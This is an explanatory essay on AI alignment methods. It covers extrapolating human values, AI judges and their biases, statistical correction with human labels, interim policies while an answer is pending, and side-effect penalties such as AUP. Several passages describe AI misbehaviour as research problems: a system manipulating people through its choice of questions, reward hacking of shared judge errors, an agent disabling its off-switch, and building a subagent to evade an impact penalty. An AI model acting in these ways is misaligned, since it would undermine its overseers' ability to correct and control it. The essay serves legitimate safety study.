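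Finally, designers could leave the matter to an accountable body, such as a court, a legislature or an ethics committee. Its members would have no better access to what people meant, but they could give reasons, hear objections and reverse a decision that turned out badly, and the people affected would know whom to hold responsible. This seems the best option when the system needs one policy for everybody, and it also addresses whose answer governs when people disagree. However, it is slow, and the body would have authority over only some of the people a powerful system would affect.

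### Extrapolating beyond human guidance

Under Armstrong's plan, an AI would consult people at first, then keep extending their values by itself past the point where they can guide it. On AXRP, he calls asking a human a "stopgap" for current systems.

The plan begins with a measure of how much the candidates conflict:

conflict = Σ f(r) × m(r) − m(Σ f(r) × r).

Here f(r) is the weight of candidate r, which is higher if r is simple and fits the labelled data well. The function m gives the best expected score any policy can achieve under a reward. If the weights add up to 1, the conflict equals the value of a perfectly reliable answer about which candidate is right. For the papers on the desk, it is 10 − 3 = 7. When the conflict passes a threshold, the system becomes more cautious and asks people about the candidates that are hardest to satisfy together.

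Asking people stops working as the system gets better at predicting their answers. Suppose it can predict that people will favour liberty if it first mentions prisoners, and relief from pain if it first mentions hospital patients. It could then choose its own reward by choosing which question to ask. Armstrong suggests training it on examples of manipulative and honest questions so that it prefers honest ones. Eventually, however, it might be able to get any answer using questions that count as honest by the standards it has learned, and to influence those standards too. He argues that people would then have nothing left to teach it, so it should complete the extrapolation itself, with an extra layer of caution.

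One objection to letting the system decide is that people would lose their check on it at the stage where its errors would be hardest to notice. If its idea of an honest question or a reasonable extension is slightly wrong, it will use the same faulty idea to judge the result. People may also have a right to make the decision even when the system can predict their answer and would learn nothing by asking. A patient's consent matters even if the surgeon knows what the patient will say. And if there is no fact about the right balance between liberty and pain, the system would be making a choice on people's behalf, however well it understood them. Armstrong himself says that no theory shows this kind of extrapolation must succeed or must fail, and that the question is mostly experimental.

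A related dispute is about how far any system could extend human concepts with a guarantee of safety. It began with *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center (ARC) report about an AI that predicts the results of plans. Such a predictor could show people a future that looks good but is bad. A second component, the reporter, would use the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" This requires matching the predictor's concepts to human ones, which is called ontology identification.

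*Implications of automated ontology identification* asks what would follow if an algorithm could use a limited set of easy, labelled cases to produce a reporter that answers yes-or-no questions about harder ones. The reporter must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no". It must also correctly answer "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set. Designers could then add the new cases to the easy set and run the algorithm again, repeatedly. The process would seem to end only when the reporter could answer every case, including ones that require knowledge of human values, even though the original labels covered only factual questions. The post argues that this is implausible, which is a reason to doubt that such an algorithm exists, but it doesn't formally prove that one is impossible.

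Critics objected that small errors accumulate as the process repeats. A reporter that is wrong once in 1,024 cases would add about 512 wrong labels over half a million new cases. Critics also objected that the process could keep making progress forever without covering every case. For example, an essay classifier could learn to handle one more trailing space each round and never learn to judge a harder essay. The post's defender conceded that the process needed a stronger guarantee, such as solving a fixed share of the remaining cases each round.

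Other critics objected that repetition can't create information the first labels lacked. The defender agreed, but replied that the repeated steps might only work out what those labels already implied. Their real disagreement is over how much the labels imply about unfamiliar cases.

Another reply was that the reporter doesn't need an answer for everything. It could output "ambiguous" when a diamond has been taken apart and reassembled, and a planner could avoid such outcomes. In many other cases, the diamond is unambiguously in the vault but people can't see it. Extending the reporter to those cases would supply missing facts without settling any question of value. This seems the most promising use of automation, and the argument about repetition doesn't rule it out.

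It is hard to recognise where the plain cases end. In the defender's example, a robot surgeon turns a pet dog into its mirror image. Its organs work perfectly, but its molecules are also reversed, so it can't digest any food on Earth and starves. Owners who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would call the dog healthy, and even after it died, an autopsy would show nothing wrong. A reporter could treat all mirror-imaging as ambiguous, but it would then reject harmless plans for diamonds, since a mirror-image diamond is just as good as the original. Somebody would also have to think of a separate rule for the next transformation of this kind.

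## Can an AI judge answer in place of a person?

Most queries are more ordinary than the mirror-image dog, and people could answer them. But a system may have thousands of queries, and people's time is expensive. An AI judge is a model, usually a language model, that answers queries in place of a person.

The judge receives each query in a prompt. The prompt in *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) contains a description of the task, the user's principles for judging, and a few worked examples. A judge can choose an option, give a probability for each option, or refer the query to a person.

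For a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle, the answer depends heavily on those principles. If they specify that the coin matters, the judge only has to apply them. If they don't, and every example has the coin at the right-hand end, the judge has to guess what the designers meant from the same ambiguous evidence as the system. The judge may guess better because it has learned from a lot of human writing about games, but the designers would have to test that.

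Anthropic popularized the approach in 2022 with Constitutional AI. A model compared chatbot replies for harmlessness using a list of written principles, and its choices trained a reward model. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. Researchers call the general method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

### How often judges agree with people

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that strong judges agreed with people's preferences between chatbot replies more than 80% of the time, a result that *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites. Some recent figures are higher. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour, the judge agreed with six annotators in 86.7% of comparisons, and the annotators agreed with one another in 88.9%.

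AI judges do much worse on other tasks. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts compared the outputs of two models on each of 100 samples. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with the experts' majority 50.0% of the time, and a majority vote of three judges agreed 69.2% of the time. A good agreement rate on one task is therefore weak evidence of a good rate on another.

An AI judge is far cheaper than a person. At $30 an hour, a comparison that takes a person one minute costs 50 cents. If the judge processes 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per comparison at an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, each comparison costs 0.4 cents, or 1/125 as much.

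### Position, length and familiarity

Many AI judges change their answer when the two options swap places. Brocai and Becker (2026) measured this in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, using six judges and school texts that teachers had compared for difficulty. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs that teachers' ratings placed furthest apart, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. For Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, the figures were 46% and 9%.

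The direction of the bias also varied. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdict depended on the order, the first text won 97% of the time with the school texts and 3% of the time with student essays. Designers therefore can't remove the bias with one fixed adjustment, but they can ask about each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.

Brocai and Becker argue that such inconsistency does little harm when the aim is to rank many texts, because mistakes about nearly equal texts barely affect the ranking. A judge that is right about clear pairs and decides close ones by length would still produce a good ranking. But if a system sent it only close pairs, its answers would mostly show which option was longer.

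AI judges also tend to favour their own text. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, later research linked this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, whichever model wrote it. An agent built on the same model as its judge could benefit from this bias.

A judge can be very consistent and still disagree with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes an experiment in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with people's. Disagreement among the people does not explain the weak correlation, because *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 between the ratings of its nine annotators.

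### Agreement on disputed cases

Most of these agreement rates are averages that include many easy cases, while a system that chooses its queries well asks about the cases where the candidates disagree. Suppose the candidates disagree on 2% of cases, and a judge matches people on 30% of those and 97% of the rest. Its overall agreement rate is 95.7%, but it is usually wrong on the 2% it would be asked about.

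Some reported agreement rates leave out the harder cases. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), for every kind of label except one, the judge matched people on 84–96% of the items on which both annotators agreed. The exception had four categories, and the judge matched people on 44.9% of those items, or 85.2% after the researchers merged the categories into two.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested harder cases, collecting 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies to open-ended requests and 25 human comparisons for each of 500 pairs. Scores from judges, reward models and ordinary language models all correlated less with people's average opinion when replies were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. The paper suggests that this is because developers mostly train models on clearer comparisons. Part of the drop would occur even if the judge's errors stayed the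 same size, because small errors are enough to change the order of nearly equal replies.

If the same cases were hard for AI judges and for people, designers could predict where a judge needed checking. The evidence on this is mixed. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that models were less certain about questions that split three human annotators. But *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which used ratings of summaries, found only a weak correlation between the cases unusually hard for judges and those unusually hard for people.

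None of these studies chose its cases by looking for disagreement between candidate rewards, but such disagreement does not necessarily make a question hard for people. Most people could easily say whether they meant the coin or the wall. An AI judge that learned from data similar to the system's, however, may extrapolate in the same way, make the same mistake, and so agree with the system's top candidate.

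### Correcting a judge with twenty human answers

Suppose candidates A and B disagree on 1,000 cases, and an AI judge prefers A in 950 of them. The designers ask people about 20 of the 1,000 cases, chosen at random, and they prefer B in 15.

If the system had treated the judge's answers as independent and 80% reliable, it would have put the odds in favour of A at 4⁹⁰⁰ to 1. More answers from the judge would only make this worse. Another 100,000 cases would show more precisely how often the judge backs A, but the designers want to know how often people do. Asking the judge again about the same cases wouldn't help either, just as repeating a question doesn't help when a person has misunderstood it.

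The 20 human answers are enough to detect the error. If people backed A in 95% of the disputed cases, the chance of their backing B in at least 15 of 20 would be less than one in a thousand trillion.

To correct the estimate, the designers compare the judge with people on the sampled cases. Suppose they find this:

| | People back A | People back B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge backs A | 5 | 14 | 19 |
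| Judge backs B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the sample to measure the judge's average error and subtracts it from the judge's average on the other cases. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula for yes-or-no labels, which in words is

estimate = judge's average on the other cases − average of (judge − person) on the sample.

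An answer of A counts as 1 and an answer of B as 0. The judge chooses A in 931 of the other 980 cases, or 95%, so the estimated share of disputed cases in which people would choose A is 0.95 − (19 − 5)/20 = 0.25.

The 20 human answers give the same 25% without the judge, and they are slightly more precise on their own. The standard error, a measure of the likely sampling error, is about 10.3 percentage points with PPI and 9.7 without it. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this loss by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ:

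estimate = people's average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the other cases − judge's average on the sample).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human answers. The best value here, about 0.26, lowers the standard error to 9.6 points, so the judge's 1,000 answers have added almost no precision. An exact 95% interval from the human answers alone runs from about 9% to 49%, so the designers can be fairly confident that people prefer B on most of these cases.

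A better judge would have saved more human answers. Suppose people backed A and B equally often, and the judge agreed with them 90% of the time, with its mistakes split evenly between the two directions. With 20 human answers, adding the judge would then cut the standard error from 11.2 points to 7.2. People alone would need about 48 answers to match that. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that no correction method can save more than half of the human answers if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

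The correction works only if the sample is random, because the judge's error on specially chosen cases may differ from its error on the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on PPI assumes the sampling scheme is fixed in advance, although some recent extensions allow the choice of cases to depend on earlier answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels, partly because an earlier study found that PPI sometimes does worse than using human labels alone when there are very few.

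PPI corrects an average but doesn't change the judge's 1,000 individual answers. The corrected average is enough to reject A, but it doesn't establish B. If the designers meant B and people answer correctly 95% of the time, the chance that five or more of 20 answers favor A is 0.3%. The designers should look at those five cases, which may share something that neither candidate represents, such as a full mug.

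### Sending uncertain cases to people

An AI judge could answer the queries where its confidence is high and refer the rest to a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to set the confidence threshold so that the judge's answers agree with people at a chosen rate. The method starts with a very high threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step, it uses cases that people have already labelled to calculate a cautious upper limit on how often the judge disagrees with people above the threshold, and it stops before that limit exceeds the permitted rate.

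An AI judge's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether people would agree with it. GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on 72% of comparisons in one data set, but its stated probabilities were off by about 22 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high. Jung and colleagues reduced the error to 9.5 points by prompting the model five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's choices, and averaging the results.

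They then gave each case to a cheap model and passed it to stronger models only when the cheap one was unsure. On real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement with people, the system answered 63% of the cases and met the target in 91% of repeated trials. GPT-4 without a threshold agreed with people 78.5% of the time. With a target of 80%, another version of the system answered 78% of the cases for about a fifth of the cost of sending everything to GPT-4.

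The system didn't answer the remaining cases, which a designer could send to people. In a separate check with a target of 90%, annotators agreed with one another less on the unanswered cases (81.5%) than on the others (90.2%), so the unanswered cases were the more contentious ones. The models are now old, but the method doesn't depend on a particular model.

The guarantee is an average over cases like those used to set the threshold. If those are ordinary cases, the judge can meet an 85% target and still be wrong about most disputed cases, because disputed cases are rare. Jung and colleagues found that the guarantee still held when the replies came from different chatbots, but a splintered concept could be a much larger change. Designers can set the threshold using disputed cases instead, but the judge may then qualify to answer very few of them.

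Routing also needs a judge that is less confident when it is wrong. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared passages for relevance to a search, and one model's average confidence was 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong. No confidence threshold would separate that model's right answers from its wrong ones very well.

Xu and colleagues instead look for mistakes by training a reward model on the judge's labels for every pair of replies. The labels that fit the reward model worst are the most likely to be wrong, so people check many of these, and the process repeats. On two collections of human preferences, the labels became as accurate as a fully human-labelled set after people had labelled 6–7% of the pairs.

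This works when the judge's mistakes stand out from the rest of its labels. In the example with 1,000 disputed cases, the judge's usual answer is the mistake. A reward model trained on the judge's labels would learn to favor A, and the 50 labels for B would look wrong. Without asking anyone, the method reverses the labels that conflict most with the reward model, so it might change some of those 50 to A. Xu and colleagues ask people about a small sample of the labels that fit the reward model best, but that sample is less than 0.1% of the data and could easily contain no disputed cases.

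### Panels of different judges

If judges made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote among several would be much more reliable than one judge. Kohli tested this with nine judges from seven model families. The judges read pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. Each of the 1,000 pairs already had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli chose as many contested pairs as clear ones.

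He measured the overlap between judges by the average correlation φ between their errors. For k judges, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

With φ = 0.391, nine judges give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more such judges could never raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. A system that asked people only when the judges disagreed would miss all of these errors.

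The panel also did no better than its best member, except for a difference on the first test that is too small to matter:

| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the sentence pairs described above) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (another set of sentence pairs) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the better explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (comparing chatbot replies) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

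Designers need human answers to find out which judge is best, so the second column isn't available for free.

Judges from different companies were hardly more independent than judges from the same one. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while the two OpenAI models correlated at 0.44. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Weighting the votes by estimated reliability didn't help much either, and the Dawid–Skene method lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may give different figures.

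Other panels have done somewhat better. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judge configurations to label products in online shops. The panel amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes but still beat every individual judge. Correlations between judges were 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which asked people to compare chatbot replies containing advertising, a vote of eight general-purpose judges was less accurate than one 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences from the same task.

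### Searching for behaviour the judges overrate

An agent that trains on a judge's scores will look for behaviour that scores highly, including behaviour that the judge overrates. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analysed how far a panel protects against this. In a simple version of their model, each judge's score has three parts:

score = true quality + error shared by all the judges + error particular to this judge.

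Averaging J judges divides the variance of the errors particular to each judge by J, but leaves their shared error unchanged. Disagreement between the judges depends only on the particular errors, so a panel can agree closely on a score that is far too high.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' shared error can't be determined from their scores alone. If some behaviour were worse than supposed by any amount, and every judge's error were larger by the same amount, the scores would not change. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's result about rewards and biases, the missing information has to come from outside the data, in this case from people's answers.

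Searching harder makes a shared error more damaging. Suppose a system generates K options and picks the one with the highest average score. If the variance of the averaged error is at most v and large errors are rare enough, the expected overestimate for the chosen option, apart from any constant offset, is at most

√(2v ln K).

With v = 1, this limit is about 1.2 for two options, 2.6 for 32 and 3.7 for 1,000. Adding judges lowers v, but not below the variance of the error they share. If every judge mistakes videos of happy people for real happy people, an agent that searches for high scores may find the videos, and all the judges will rate the result highly.

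Afrin and Shihab also tested five judges on school-level maths problems, whose answers they could check exactly. A small model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 problems. The solution with the highest average score was correct for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct solution. Using five judges raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge, and none of the five other ways of combining or choosing judges clearly beat a plain average. Only 3% of the small model's solutions were correct, so this is a narrow test, and it involved no human judgements.

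The same search can make a sample of human answers out of date. Twenty answers about randomly chosen examples of what an agent did before training don't measure the judge's error on behaviour the agent discovers later. Designers would need to draw new random samples as training goes on.

### Helping a person to answer

AI models can also help a person answer instead of answering for them. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. In a critique, one model points out possible mistakes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read and the human judges could not. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help.

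In that experiment, the debaters could quote the story, and the system checked their quotations. This kind of help suits queries where the person lacks facts. A critic could point out that the robot hand may only be in front of the ball, and the person could ask for the side view. When the question is whether the designers meant the coin or the wall, there is no such text to check, and a persuasive argument might change the person's answer without bringing it closer to what the designers meant. Debaters that learned from the same data as the system may also share its blind spots, and then neither would mention the feature that matters.

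People can also help AI judges. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) showed judges how human annotators had answered a prompt before the judges assessed a new reply to it. The judges then agreed more with one another and with the authors' own careful labels. This method reuses people's answers, but a person still has to answer each new prompt first.

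## How should the agent act while the answer is pending, and is doing nothing safe?

A person or an AI judge takes time to answer a query, and the agent has to behave somehow in the meantime. Suppose the household robot has asked its owner about the papers on the desk, and the owner is in a meeting. The robot could do any of the following.

| Interim policy | Example | What the robot needs to know |
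|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stand still | What will happen in the house if it stands still |
| Take only steps that every candidate approves | Dust the shelves and leave the papers alone | All the surviving candidates, and what each one approves |
| Keep options open | Carry on with other work, but avoid anything that limits what it can do later | Which actions would rule out later ones |
| Make a reversible provisional choice | Stack the papers neatly | That it can undo the choice, and at what price |
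| Act on the best guess | File the papers | The candidates' probabilities and the payoffs |

The agent could also average the candidate rewards, as the prudent ACE agent did in CoinRun, or guard against the worst case. For the worst case, *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) found that minimising the greatest possible regret worked much better than maximising the guaranteed reward.

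While an answer is pending, stacking the papers can be the best action because the robot can still throw them away or file them afterwards. It was never the best action when the robot could act only once. In CoinRun, running right fits both "get the coin" and "move right" until the character reaches the coin, so the agent can set off before anyone answers. Such steps can still be wrong if the correct reward is not among the candidates, for example if the owner wants nobody to touch the shelves.

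### When doing nothing does harm

Stopping is a poor default if a process is already running, even though it seems to require no knowledge of what people want. A CoinRun character that stands still may be hit by a moving obstacle. A car that stops steering on a bend will leave the road, and a patient may depend on a drug that the agent delivers through a pump.

Delay can also remove options. If the owner has asked the agent to book a flight and the last seat sells while the agent waits, the answer will come too late. Other people may also be relying on the agent. Staff who expect a nightly backup won't make their own, so an agent that pauses the backup to ask a question leaves them less protected than if they had never had the agent.

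Doing nothing can be unsafe, because one of the candidate rewards may count an omission as harm. Suppose a care robot doesn't know whether its designers meant "don't injure the patient" or "keep the patient from injury". If the patient starts to fall, standing still is acceptable under the first candidate and a serious failure under the second. The robot therefore has to evaluate inaction under each candidate, like any other action.

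Someone also has to decide what "doing nothing" means. For the drug pump, it could mean stopping the flow, keeping the present rate, or handing control to a nurse. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define doing nothing as what would happen if the agent were switched off for one time step. They point out that this works badly for a car on a winding road, where following the road would be a better default, but such a default is hard to define for every task at once.

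### Three baselines

The definition matters because several methods for keeping options open measure an agent's effects against a baseline, a state in which the agent did less or nothing. The agent then maximises

reward − β × (deviation from the baseline).

The number β sets how heavily the agent weighs its side effects. The agent should weigh them lightly enough to break some eggs for an omelette, but heavily enough not to break a vase for a slightly shorter route across a room.

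| Baseline | The present state is compared with | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state the agent started in | The agent prevents changes that other people make |
| Never having acted | The state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing all along | The agent undoes its own good work |
| Stopping now | The state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action | Delayed effects can escape the penalty |

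Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the first failure, which they call interference, with a sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can no longer be reached, so an agent with the starting-state baseline takes the dish off the belt.

In their example of the second failure, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it lasts. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior called offsetting.

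The third baseline, stepwise inaction, avoids both failures because it compares each action with doing nothing at that moment and penalises it only once. But it can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage. The fix is to compare two simulated futures in which the agent does nothing further, one with its latest action and one without it.

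The remedy creates another problem. Suppose a robot turns on a tap to fill a bucket, and the sink will overflow unless the robot turns the tap off. The simulation includes the whole flood in the penalty for opening the tap. One step later, the flood is what would happen if the robot did nothing, so leaving the tap running adds no further penalty, and turning it off adds one if the penalty covers every kind of change. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) examines this conflict between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. Some offsetting is desirable, such as turning off the tap, but the baseline alone can't distinguish it from harmful offsetting, such as breaking a rescued vase.

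With the third baseline, doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, even when the care robot's patient is falling. The agent also gets no penalty for damage that doing nothing would have caused. In the car on the winding road, doing nothing would lead to a crash that spills the coffee, so the agent gets no penalty if it spills the coffee itself.

### Keeping states within reach

The deviation needs a measure as well as a baseline. A simple one is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, but that gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead use relative reachability, which averages over all possible states:

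deviation = average over states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(present; s), 0).

R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. It is the highest expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps taken to reach s and γ is at most 1. With γ = 1, it is the highest probability of ever reaching s. The "max" means that only losses of reachability count.

Suppose a room contains several vases, and every combination of intact and broken vases is a possible state. Breaking one vase makes the half of the states in which it is intact unreachable, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75, and a third to 0.875. After ten broken vases it is 0.999, and breaking an eleventh adds almost nothing. This happens because the measure weights all states equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback, which would bring back some of the questions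 to humans that the penalty was supposed to avoid.

The tests used small grid worlds. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route under all three baselines. The simpler measure failed under all three, because moving the box in either direction is irreversible in the strict sense. In the sushi test, the agent using relative reachability interfered only under the starting-state baseline. In the vase test, most versions that used the "never having acted" baseline put the vase back.

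Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each test and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true goal. The results therefore show what the penalty can do when β is well chosen. A designer who is still waiting to learn the true goal can't choose β this way.

### Keeping goals within reach

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) extends the idea from states to goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary rewards in addition to its main one. For each auxiliary reward i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued reward i as well as possible, with later rewards discounted. Writing ∅ for the null action, the agent maximises

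R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose the agent could earn 10 under each of two auxiliary rewards after doing nothing. If pushing a crate into a corner would reduce these amounts to 4 and 9, the total change is 7 out of 20. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 7/20, or about 0.23.

The auxiliary rewards don't have to include the correct one. In the experiments, each auxiliary reward gave every state a random number between 0 and 1, and in one test as few as five of these rewards were enough to prevent the side effect. This works because many goals depend on the same things. For example, a crate stuck in a corner is a loss under any goal that involves moving it. A system that already has candidate rewards could use them as the auxiliary set, and the penalty would then measure how much an action changes what the agent can achieve once it knows the answer.

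AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. The penalty on gains matters, for example, when people are about to switch the agent off. Disabling the off-switch would increase what the agent could achieve under nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five grid worlds. The agent was supposed to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

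| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Relative reachability, "never having acted" | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| AUP, starting state | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| AUP, "never having acted" | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| AUP, "stopping now", losses only | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
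| AUP, "stopping now", without simulated futures | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| AUP, "stopping now", with simulated futures | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The second-to-last row shows how much delayed effects matter. The shutdown came two steps after the start, so a comparison of single steps penalized the agent 1 unit (before scaling) for disabling the switch. Comparing an active agent with one that was shut down would have given a penalty of about 250. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and penalized gains, so the table is stronger evidence for those two choices than for AUP's auxiliary goals.

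The agents with simulated futures also had a perfect model of a very small world. The parameter λ must be set carefully. In these tests, finishing the task ended the episode and left the agent unable to do anything else, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

### Weighing the present against the answer

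Neither method says how much the agent should sacrifice to keep its options open. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derive this from the chance that an answer will come. They assume that people reveal the complete true reward at a random time that the agent can't influence. If the chance of an answer is p at every step, the best interim policy treats each state as worth

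(1 − p) × (average reward of the state) + p × (average of the best achievable rewards from that state).

Both averages weight each candidate by its probability. The agent also discounts the future more steeply, multiplying its discount factor by 1 − p, because the interim policy may end at any step.

Suppose the agent can stay in either of two states. The first has an average reward of 5 but leaves only 20 achievable after the answer, and the second has an average reward of 2 but leaves 50. If an answer takes 5 steps on average, then p is 0.2 and the states are worth 8 and 11.6, so the agent should keep its options open. If an answer takes 20 steps on average, then p is 0.05 and the states are worth 5.75 and 4.4, so the agent should take the higher reward now. As the expected wait grows without limit, the agent does best by maximising the average reward. Keeping options open is only worthwhile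 if the agent expects to learn which of them people want.

Turner and colleagues used this theory to score AUP in the crate and person tests, with the answer arriving at step 10. Across 1,000 random true rewards, AUP beat an agent without a penalty 78% of the time in the crate test, with a median advantage of 10.27. In the person test, it did so 49% of the time, with a median advantage of −0.03. The researchers are unsure why the results differ.

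When the true reward was the intended one (reach the goal without the side effect), AUP's advantage over an agent that ignored side effects was 472 in one test and 495 in the other. When the true reward was the exact opposite, AUP was behind by 2 and 20. AUP was designed to do well under the intended reward, so its small losses under the opposite one are more informative. They mean the AUP agent remained almost as able to pursue the opposite goal as the agent that ignored side effects.

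The paper doesn't derive AUP from the theory, and it warns that an agent with more options may also have more ways to resist correction.

### Armstrong's subagent objection

AUP's penalty depends on the abilities of one particular agent. Armstrong argued that the agent could get around it by building a subagent with the same main goal. Suppose the household robot builds a second robot that rearranges the house to meet the first robot's goal. The second robot also restrains or assists the first, keeping the first robot's abilities where they would be if it had done nothing. The penalty is then close to zero, although the two robots together have far more power than before. An appendix extends the argument to the "never having acted" baseline, where the construction works less neatly, especially in a changing world.

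How much a subagent weakens the penalty depends on what the penalty requires. In Armstrong's analysis of the "never having acted" baseline, a rule to preserve an ability works, because the first agent must still have that ability. A rule against ever having an ability fails, because the subagent can have it instead. A rule to keep an ability constant, like AUP's, prevents losses but not gains. This is a problem for AUP, because its penalty on gains was what kept the agent from disabling the off-switch.

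Defenders replied that building a capable subagent takes many steps, and that the penalty would apply to those steps if they increased the first agent's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. Critics answered that a clever agent needs only one way to build a subagent without increasing that ability. Neither side had an experiment with a capable agent to settle this. Armstrong regards the problem as another case of splintering. The formula and the ordinary idea of power agree in typical situations but differ in extreme ones, so an agent would have to extrapolate the concept of power as well as its reward.

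*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses a different weakness, the choice of λ. It replaces AUP's Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent is in use, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This improves on a fixed λ for an agent that makes many small decisions, but the guarantee is much less reassuring when a single mistake would be irreversible.

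In slides for the Future of Life Institute (2019), Krakovna asked whether measuring side effects is useful, or if agents could learn from people to avoid them. Her 2018 paper had favoured a built-in penalty because it is hard to tell how far an agent will generalise from the situations in which people gave it feedback. It also suggested combining the penalty with human feedback, so that people have to give less of it.

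### Changing only what people have permitted

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) describe the world as a list of features, such as whether each door is open and whether each carpet is clean. The agent sorts these into free features, which it knows it may change; locked features, which it knows it must not change; and unknown features. Until it hears otherwise, it treats unknown features as locked and follows the best plan that changes only free ones. Asking questions can only improve on this interim plan.

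The agent doesn't ask about every unknown feature. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route dirties a carpet. The next two go through a closed door, and each requires moving a different box. The fourth goes through the same door but around the boxes. The robot never asks about a third box and another door, because it would have no reason to touch them whatever the user said.

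To find the features that matter, the robot first plans as if it could change all the unknown features, and notes which ones the plan changes. It then treats some of those as locked and plans again, repeating until no new features appear. Here it finds four relevant features, which can be locked or unlocked in 16 combinations. The robot needs to solve only five planning problems, because the other combinations would give plans it has already found.

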